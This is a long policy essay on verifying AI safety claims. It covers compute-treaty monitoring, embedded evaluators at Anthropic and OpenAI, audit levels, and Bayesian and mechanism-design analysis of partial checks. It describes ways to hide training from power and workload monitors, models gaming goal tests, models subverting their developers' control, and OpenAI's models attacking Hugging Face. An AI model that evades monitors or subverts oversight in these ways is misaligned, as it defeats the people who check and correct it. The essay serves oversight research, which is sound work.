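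An electricity meter is a weak way to detect extra work. Kimpson and colleagues found that a 16-bit operation on the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on which numbers the chip multiplied. A can run its declared work at the low end of this range, while B has to allow for the high end, so A can use the difference in energy for hidden work. In the worst case, B could not use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's ordinary capacity.

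This figure is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that the hidden work only multiplies zeros. But a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41 percent. With the tightest restrictions, including repeating the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. At the site in the example, an electricity meter alone would not reduce the 16 units, because the chips' lack of free time already sets a tighter limit.

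B might do better by making idle chips unusable. It could fill their memory with random data and demand random pieces back within a tight deadline. A could not load a hidden model without overwriting some of the data. Cankaya estimates that filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes. Researchers have only begun to test the idea.

### Sites that nobody declared

All these figures describe a site that B knows about, and no measurement there limits what A can do at a secret site. If A had a secret site with 300,000 chips, the known site would still show 92 units explained and 8 unexplained.

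Public evidence locates only a small share of the world's advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI has used sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the sites that house 15 percent of the 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million without a known owner. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. But smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, so a treaty with a low threshold would be harder to enforce.

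Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and then check that they stay where their owners declared them. This works better for new chips than for those already sold. If A had secretly set aside 2 percent of the 4.5 million chips before the treaty began, it would have 90,000 untracked chips.

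Security devices attached to chips would not solve this problem by themselves. In *Part III* of their series on such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say states would also need a registry of factories, chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies that look for violations.

A secret project also needs many people, any of whom might reveal it. The published lists of contributors have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and they leave out many of the people who built and ran the data centres. However, a state can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the work.

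### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could cover all four parts of B's task, so B would not have to rely on any single layer.

| Layer | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Enclaves and signed records of the software | Chips that rival states could both trust; replacing 4 million existing chips might cost $120 billion |
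| Network recorders | Commercial recorders, which stock exchanges already use | A tested version that neither side can subvert |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated computations | Sensors and laboratory tests | Reliable estimates of computing from sensor data, and clusters that both sides can secure |
| Whistleblower programmes | Long experience in other industries | Safe contact with staff whom a state is watching |
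| Interviews with staff | Long experience in arms control | A reliable way to detect practised lies |
| National intelligence | Existing agencies | Evidence that third countries can check |

States could start using the last three layers soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

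Estimates of how long this will take vary widely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept of their system within about 36 months, and think special verification chips would take six to ten years. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration recorder in a few months, but have not yet built one.

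### The reference warhead

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm it is real, but the state can't let them learn its design. One approach puts a computer between the detector and the inspector, so the inspector sees only "yes" or "no". Both sides then have to trust the computer. Cankaya writes that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

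In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that doesn't use this computer. It compares the object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through each into a set of detectors. The host state first secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If 300 neutrons should get through at one spot and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads 700. Every detector behind a genuine warhead then shows about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design. If the object has a different shape or material, some detectors show other totals.

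The host could try to load one set of detectors for the reference and another for a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set to use with which object. Each round has a one-in-two chance of exposing the trick, so it would go undetected through five rounds only about 3 percent of the time.

This shows only that the two objects match. If the reference is a fake, an identical fake will pass every round, so somebody must first establish that the reference is genuine by means other than the neutron measurements. Inspectors could choose the reference themselves from a missile on active duty, which probably carries a real warhead because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defences. The comparison also can't reveal warheads in a store that the inspectors don't know about.

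Monitoring AI chips can have the same problem with references. Software can identify AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, then tested five disguises against a system that learns the pattern of electric current a chip draws during permitted work. The system detected all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, but raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips, one per chip, would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

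The system needs an initial recording of permitted work as its reference. If the recording leaves out some permitted activity, constant false alarms will reveal the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training, with no false alarms on permitted work to expose the problem. B could make its own recording by running the declared work on similar chips in a cluster it controls. Baker and colleagues warn that this may also fail if the chips contain a hidden backdoor.

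## Evaluators working inside the company

An AI company can let inspectors in without the years of negotiation that rival states may need to agree on equipment for checking each other. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies have since brought in evaluators, but on very different terms.

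### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's offices and equipment. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, adds that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

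METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and other donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept a significant number of free tokens for running the companies' models.

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and information about its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they covered.

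These terms are better for readers than those of METR's assessment of research speed, which began before the new arrangement and let Anthropic redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from that assessment, and none of its three examples of the new categories obviously covers such forecasts. If METR still can't publish them next time, the categories are broader than they appear.

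Anthropic wants evaluators to see the information it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

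A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes their terms at length. Each organisation has its own task and gets the access OpenAI agrees it needs for that task, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

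METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will test four specific claims about OpenAI's models. Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

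Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, so they are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Internal systems | Roughly those that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Those agreed for the assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Freely with pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
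| What the company may redact | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they are justified | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system was off for most of June. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs, if its access covers them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that it had declined and how this limited the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, and people can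 later hold OpenAI to a formal statement. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence most likely to surprise the company.

Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack chat. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

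OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic explained the redactions in METR's assessment of research speed by saying that the information could speed up other developers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period for fixing problems before findings are published. Security researchers usually accept such delays, because attackers can exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. That reason does not apply to a finding about something that has already happened, such as a model's attempt to deceive its developer,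 unless the report would show others how to repeat it.

### What an insider can check

In 2025 METR had to ask OpenAI whether training had put pressure on GPT-5 to hide its reasoning, and METR could not verify the answer. Apollo will now receive relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, so it can look for such pressure itself. At Anthropic, METR can compare a statement in a draft risk report with the records behind it and question the people who produced those records.

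Evaluators had already found weaknesses through this kind of access on shorter visits. METR's *Updates* include two tests of the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In the first, reported in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses. In the second, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Honest answers to a questionnaire could have left out these weaknesses, because companies can't report flaws they don't know about.

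Evaluators inside the company can also notice that something is missing, but only if they look beyond the records that its safety staff already use. With the same tools as Anthropic's risk team, METR's six staff might also have overlooked the contractors' platforms that lacked weapons filters. Von Arx's complaint about Slack matters because conversations with employees, she says, help evaluators find their blind spots.

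Working inside the company also reduces the risk of leaks. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near misses. A company could reasonably cite them as grounds for not sending METR its secrets, but they are a much weaker reason for refusing to show METR those secrets on a company laptop in a company office. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise argues that evaluators inside a company can see more under tighter security.

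The public gains less from the arrangement than the evaluators do. Readers no longer have to rely only on Anthropic for the facts in a risk report, since METR can check some of them. But they can't see most of what METR sees, so they have to trust its choice of what to examine and its interpretation of what it finds. They need more trust to accept METR's judgement on whether research has doubled in speed than to accept its report of a gap in a log, because researchers at both organisations found much of the evidence about speed ambiguous.

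### What each level of assurance permits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This access can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can conclude |
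|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company supplies | Mainly whether a particular system has the stated properties |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | How the company as a whole handles its risks, as well as how its systems behave |
| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, with the full range of relevant systems and processes open to them | The same, with greater confidence |
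| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to mislead them | That the company has not deceived them about anything that matters |

The group recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's position at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2. Apollo's is harder to place, because Apollo has deep access to some systems but a narrow task. Neither arrangement comes near AAL-4, since a company that wanted to deceive the evaluators could keep incriminating records out of the tools it gave them.

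Audit findings also go out of date quickly. METR's conclusion that the risks from automated research were low, for example, applied to the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but METR published it sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months, though a conclusion could still be up to three months old before readers saw the next one.

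Three members of METR's staff and two of Apollo's co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with others. Their experience presumably made its levels more realistic, but they were also helping to write the scale for grading evaluators' work, including their own.

### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but most of its objections still apply.

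Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

The financial objection is less direct. Gyges values METR's free tokens at millions of dollars and traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR split off from, as well as a RAND programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended that money to reach METR. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments within six months, so it could probably survive losing any one $10 million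 grant.

METR's reliance on AI companies for access to their models may be the greater weakness. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company it evaluates. METR can buy access to public models, but it needs the companies' permission to test unreleased ones, and much of its work depends on that access. Any evaluator of closed models has this problem, regardless of who pays its staff.

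Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR does not seem to dispute this. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from METR's side that it feels "woefully under-resourced". It is struggling to build tests fast enough, respond to all of developers' safety claims and do all the assessments that companies and governments request. Still, the three-week tests of the monitoring systems show that one or two people can find serious problems, although six can't show that nothing else is wrong in a company of Anthropic's size.

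The last objection is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for the government and the law requires their presence. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers. Anthropic has given up its veto, which partly answers the related worry that it could suppress a bad report. It would also face questions if it ended the arrangement, but those questions would do the least harm when it could cite an emergency or a leak. The evaluators also know that their access depends on the company's goodwill.

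METR's published work is good evidence that it will publish criticism of a company it evaluates. It called one Anthropic report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and it published evidence that made the company's August statement about research speed look too confident. This work is weaker evidence that METR's staff never avoid questions out of friendship or caution, because outsiders can't see the questions they didn't ask.

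More people and stronger legal powers would not solve every problem. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. In September 2026, more than 100 experts signed an open letter warning that the means to verify AI safety are still lacking. If they are right, even an independent evaluator with full access could not confirm some of the companies' most important claims.

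### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, draws a practical conclusion from this problem. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of its goals only because training taught it to game them.
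2. What companies say about this risk is too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.
3. Reducing the risk durably will probably require shared technical standards that apply to every company.
4. Nobody can write good standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what companies do about it and how well that works.
5. Outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing new evidence about these questions, rather than on verifying the claims that companies happen to make.
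6. They should publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

Cotra gives three reasons for the last step. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing methods privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less from speed, so they would weigh the two differently. And people can tell a good evaluator from a lenient one only if they can see the evidence. Readers would still have to trust evaluators to be honest, but not to judge a hard scientific question correctly.

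The second premise is too sweeping if it applies to every safety claim. Anthropic's statement that there was negligible training pressure on its models' reasoning was specific enough for METR to question and for the company to correct. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue. In these claims, subversion means an attempt by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it:

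- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- Monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

A single documented attempt would disprove the third claim, so evaluators with access to the records can test it. The fourth is harder to test because it is a prediction about reasoning that may not have occurred yet. The second depends on which tests count as strong, and Cotra's first premise applies because there is no agreed standard. Apollo thinks developers should make these claims, whereas Cotra was criticizing the claims they do make.

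Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its whole design on verifying or falsifying such claims. The two approaches are compatible, and OpenAI's programme includes elements of both. Apollo will test the four claims, and METR will search a training run for problems nobody has thought to make a claim about.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for Cotra's argument, as she partly concedes. Evaluators have limited time and must accept some redactions to protect trade secrets. When METR investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the events about as well as she can.

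Ten weeks later, METR published its assessment of research speed at Anthropic without most of the evidence it had found most informative. The main difference was that a rival might learn a lot about building better models from an account of how Anthropic sped up its research, but would learn little from an account of how OpenAI's models broke into another company.

Cotra's first reason for openness, that companies could copy each other's methods, therefore strengthens her case on some subjects and weakens it on others. If OpenAI copied a better way of monitoring AI agents from Anthropic, both companies would be safer. Her argument is strong for publishing incidents and safety methods, after a short delay if a flaw still needs fixing. For research speed, it supports publishing little more than summary figures and the range of plausible interpretations.

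Some evidence is still visible only to the company and its evaluators, so the public can't use it to judge the evaluators as Cotra wants. A second team could review the same hidden material and publish its own conclusion. If the two teams disagreed, readers would at least know that the evidence allowed more than one answer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full, unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The board or regulators could then ask about a redaction without publishing the redacted material.

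## What the cases share and how much a passed check is worth

In all eight cases, outsiders can check a rule more easily than the facts that go into it. The table shows where each check stops. People have tried seven of the checks, and the eighth, on declared training runs, is still a proposal.

| Case | Rule | Decisive input | What outsiders check | Who vouches for the input | What remains on trust |
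|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed | AI has not yet doubled the pace of progress | Test scores, the earlier pace and forecasts | The trend in the scores, and staff's explanations of it | The developer | The scores of unreleased models and, for the public, the redacted evidence |
| Reviews of safety reports | The evidence supports the stated level of risk | Test results, training history and staff's answers | The argument, and any facts the reviewers think to question | The developer | Every answer that nobody follows up |
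| Disclosure laws | The company publishes what the law requires and follows its own framework | Applicant data or internal test results | Mostly the published documents | The company | Whatever the documents omit, unless an investigator obtains the records |
| Proof of an answer | The committed model gives this answer | The committed weights | The calculation | The developer, or an evaluator who tested the same weights | That the weights are safe and the filters are on |
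| Proof about data or scores | The developer trained or tested the model correctly on the sealed data | The data, labels and test questions | The calculation | Whoever collected the data or wrote the test | That the labels are right and there is no second model |
| Secure hardware | The agreed program ran on the loaded model | The model and records in the enclave | The program's hash and the chip's signature | The developer | That the loaded model is the one on sale, and that nobody has broken into the chip |
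| Declared training runs | No run exceeds 10^26 operations | The list of chips and sites | Recorded traffic and repeated samples of the work | The state that makes the declaration | That there are no secret sites |
| Evaluators inside the company | The company's claims match its records | The internal records | The records and systems that the evaluators choose to examine | The company, though evaluators can search for themselves | For the public, the evaluators' choices and judgement |

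The calculation is trivial in some of these cases and in doubt in others. Anyone can see that 1.97 is less than 2, so proving that comparison correct would not reassure anyone about research speed. A customer who suspects that a company has secretly switched to a cheaper model doubts the calculation itself, and a zero-knowledge proof removes most of that doubt.

In most rows, someone with a stake in the result vouches for the input. But the errors that came to light at Anthropic in 2026, such as the missing weapons filters and the miscounted survey answer, look more like oversights than lies. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, but that would not reveal what the company had overlooked.

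The cases also differ in how large an undetected error could be. At a declared site, hidden work cannot exceed the capacity the state has left unexplained. No such limit applies to secret sites, unlisted platforms or discarded test runs, because the check does not cover them.

### The odds formula

A reader can estimate the value of a passed check with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It needs four numbers:

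- a: the chance that a true claim passes the check.
- q: the share of false claims that are false because of a bad input. The others are false because somebody misapplied the rule.
- d: the chance that the check catches a misapplied rule.
- e: the chance that the check catches a bad input.

A false claim with a bad input passes with probability 1 − e, and one with a misapplied rule passes with probability 1 − d. Bayes' rule then gives:

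odds after a pass = odds before × a / [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure of a claim before the check, or odds of 4 to 1. Let a be 0.95 and d be 0.99, so the rule check is nearly perfect.

| q | e | A pass multiplies the odds by | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.35 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.69 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 8.72 | 97% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured q, d or e for AI safety claims.

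In the first row, 800 of every 1,000 claims are true. Of the 200 false claims, 140 have a bad input and 60 have a misapplied rule. The check passes 760 of the true claims, all 140 claims with a bad input, and about one of the 60 with a misapplied rule. About 901 claims pass in total, and 84 percent of them are true.

A better rule check can hardly improve this result, because at most one misapplied rule might still get through. Raising d from 0.99 to 1 adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the reader's belief. But an input check that catches only one bad input in ten adds 1.3 points. A second auditor who repeats the calculation on the same data adds almost nothing, for the same reason that a better rule check doesn't.

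A failed check is much more informative than a passed one. With q at 0.7 and e at 0, a failure lowers the reader's belief from 80 to 40 percent, while a pass raises it by only four points.

### Choosing the numbers

The value of e depends on the kind of error. In the invented case of 100 dangerous tasks, a random sample of 25 answers would have a 69 percent chance of revealing the grading errors. If every bad input were of that kind, e would be 0.69, and with q at 0.7 a pass would raise belief to about 94 percent. If half of the bad inputs were instead discarded runs, which the sample cannot reveal, e would be 0.35 and a pass would raise belief to 89 percent.

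Estimating q is harder. Most of the known errors in Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports concerned inputs. Outsiders can usually spot a misapplied rule from public documents, so if misapplied rules were common, more would probably have been found. That suggests a high q for risk reports. However, q counts only false claims, and few of the known errors were large enough to change a conclusion.

Developers can also change q in response to the checks. Suppose q starts at 0.1, so that 20 of the 200 false claims rest on a bad input and 180 on a misapplied rule. Once developers know that auditors catch misapplied rules, 120 of the 180 might falsify an input instead. Then q would rise to 0.7, and a pass would be worth 84 percent instead of 97. If those 120 made no claim instead, a pass would still be worth 97 percent. A strong rule check therefore works best when inputs are also difficult to falsify.

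A developer that can choose its auditor can weaken the check further. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Suppose three auditors would each independently catch half of all bad inputs, and a developer hires all three but publishes only one passing result. With q at 0.7, that pass raises belief to about 87 percent. If the developer had to publish the first result, a pass would raise it to 92 percent.

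The formula also assumes that a correct rule applied to a correct input gives a true conclusion. That may hold for a narrow claim, such as "the model failed 3 of 100 tasks", but not for "the model is safe", because the test may be poor. If a fifth of false safety claims are false for that reason, that fifth would pass even perfect checks of the rule and the input. A pass would then raise belief in a claim from 80 percent to at most 95 percent.

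### When silence is bad news

Readers can also learn from what a developer leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, for instance because the buyer can verify them. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant, because buyers assume that whatever he withholds is bad.

To see why, suppose ten developers had 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 failures on the same test, and each can either publish its true count or say nothing. If readers assume that a silent developer had the average of 5.5, everyone with 5 or fewer gains by publishing. The remaining silent developers have 6 to 10 failures, averaging 8, so those with 6 and 7 publish as well. This continues until only the developer with 10 failures has nothing to gain from publishing.

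Milgrom's proof is more general. A salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never accept a worse assessment than he would get by telling the full truth. Buyers' assessments are correct on average, so if buyers never underrate a product, they cannot overrate one either, and the salesman gains nothing by hiding facts. Milgrom notes that the economist Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

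The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. Similarly, a reader of Anthropic's August statement on research speed could have inferred from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the figure was close to 2, because a developer with an acceleration of 1.3 would have had good reason to say "well below 2". The private version of the report shows that this guess would have been right.

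Milgrom's result holds only if the buyer can detect that the salesman is hiding something. Anthropic's policy partly meets this condition, because the company must disclose every redaction, but a discarded test run leaves no such trace. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a long risk report could do the same, but only if they knew how many tests the developer ran.

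The inference also becomes weaker when there are innocent reasons for silence. Milgrom's salesman has no reason to hide good news, but a developer may do so to protect trade secrets or dangerous details. Suppose 20 percent of the sensitive passages in a report contain bad news. The developer redacts all of these, as well as a share s of the harmless ones. The chance that a redacted passage contains bad news is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8s):

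| Share of harmless passages redacted (s) | Chance that a redaction hides bad news |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 22% |

For training methods, s is close to 1, so readers learn almost nothing from a redaction. For summary figures, s should be lower, so a missing figure is more suspicious.

A developer may also say nothing because it doesn't know. Anthropic's February risk report did not mention the contractors' platforms, and even a very suspicious reader could not have inferred from this that the filters were missing.

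Evaluators who have seen the hidden text report mixed results. Sato wrote that the redactions in METR's GPT-5 report, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, had not affected the conclusions. METR said of its pilot with four companies that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. But the examples that Anthropic withheld from its August risk report made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. A reader would often have been wrong to always assume either the worst about redactions or that they were harmless.

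An outside reviewer can replace this guesswork by saying whether the hidden material matters. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report. That question is too narrow, because a reviewer might agree with the company only because of a redacted fact. The terms for METR's November documents avoided this problem by covering every finding that depended on a redaction.

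### Which lies remain possible

Milgrom's salesman cannot lie, but most developers could get away with some lies. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied this situation by letting the set of possible statements depend on the truth. In *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, Strausz (2017) explains their main example, which fits AI testing well.

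Suppose three developers want permission for their models, which have 7, 4 and 1 failures, and a regulator wants to allow only models with fewer than 5. An auditor catches any developer that hides more than 3 failures. The developer with 7 can therefore report 4 without being caught, but not 1, and the developer with 4 can report 1.

If the regulator allows every reported count below 5, the developer with 7 failures reports 4 and gets permission. If the regulator allows only counts below 2, the developer with 4 failures reports 1 and gets permission, while the one with 7 can't get it. Under the second rule, the regulator reaches the right decision in all three cases, but only because the developer with 4 failures lied. An honest developer with 4 failures would have to keep its model off the market.

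This example contradicts a standard result in economics, the revelation principle, under which a regulator can always replace such a rule with one that makes honesty the best policy. Green and Laffont identified a condition under which the principle still holds. If a developer with 7 failures can pass for one with 4, and one with 4 can pass for one with 1, then the developer with 7 must also be able to pass for one with 1. The auditor who catches only large lies breaks this condition.

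Strausz shows how to restore honesty by separating the claim from the evidence. A person with $10 can claim to have $20 but cannot put $20 on the table. Similarly, the regulator could let the developer with 4 failures admit to 4, then ask for evidence that a developer with 7 could not produce. The regulator therefore has to specify the evidence for each claim instead of accepting whatever the developer chooses to send.

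If a regulator can't do this, it should at least know the largest lie its auditor could miss. If developers can hide 3 failures, only a reported count of 0 or 1 guarantees that the true count is below 5. A better auditor, who catches anyone hiding more than one failure, lets the regulator accept reported counts of up to 3. Better input checks also help honest developers, because the regulator needs a smaller safety margin.

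### Do partial checks give false comfort?

Critics fear that a partial check can do more harm than none, because people will read too much into a pass. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed California's earlier AI bill. Brundage and colleagues support audits, but they also warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" and that people may mistake a check of one component for an assessment of the whole company.

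The odds formula shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose a regulator approves any claim it is at least 90 percent sure of. If q is really 0.7, a passed rule check should make it only 84 percent sure, so it should ask for more evidence. But if it wrongly assumes that q is 0.1, it will be 97 percent sure and approve the claim. It will expect about 25 of the 901 claims that pass to be false, when about 141 of them are.

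*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic along with its main limitations, but a shorter account might keep only the estimate. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating next to the result which inputs they didn't check, as METR did when it printed OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Defenders of partial checks can reply that even an imperfect check rules out some lies. A company that has to prove which weights produced an answer can't secretly use a cheaper model for it. This reply is strong where the calculation is the main thing in doubt, but weak for a risk report whose arithmetic nobody questions.

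A partial check can also put a fixed statement on record for others to investigate later. If each bad input has a 10 percent chance of coming to light each year, about 41 percent of them will be known after five years. With q at 0.7, a claim that passed its rule check and then went five years without a bad input coming to light would warrant about 90 percent confidence, instead of 84. But developers replace their models much sooner than that, and after six months the same calculation gives only about 85 percent.

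Anthropic's policy speeds this up a little by requiring each risk report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one. The company disclosed the missing filters in the next report, but by then the gap had lasted eleven months.

Partial checks also make deceit harder, because more people have to take part in it or fail to notice it. Anthropic commits to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of noticing and reporting a false statement, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 percent. In practice, the chances are not independent, because most employees know nothing about some subjects, such as the contractors' platforms.

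The deterrent effect could be as valuable as the check itself. If half of the developers with false claims decided not to make them, the odds before the check would rise from 4 to 8. A passed rule check would then raise belief to about 92 percent even if it caught no bad inputs. Without deterrence, reaching that level would take an input check that catches half of them. Deterrence works only on developers who know their claim is false, so it does less to prevent oversights. But a developer that expects questions about its inputs has a reason to look for its own mistakes.

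The critics' case is weakest when people can correct a wrong conclusion before it does much harm. An employer can stop using a biased hiring tool once an investigator finds the deleted applications. But discovering the error may come too late if a model has already helped someone make a weapon, or if a company has used a misaligned model to train its successors. For claims about these risks, a regulator needs the input check before the developer uses or releases the model.
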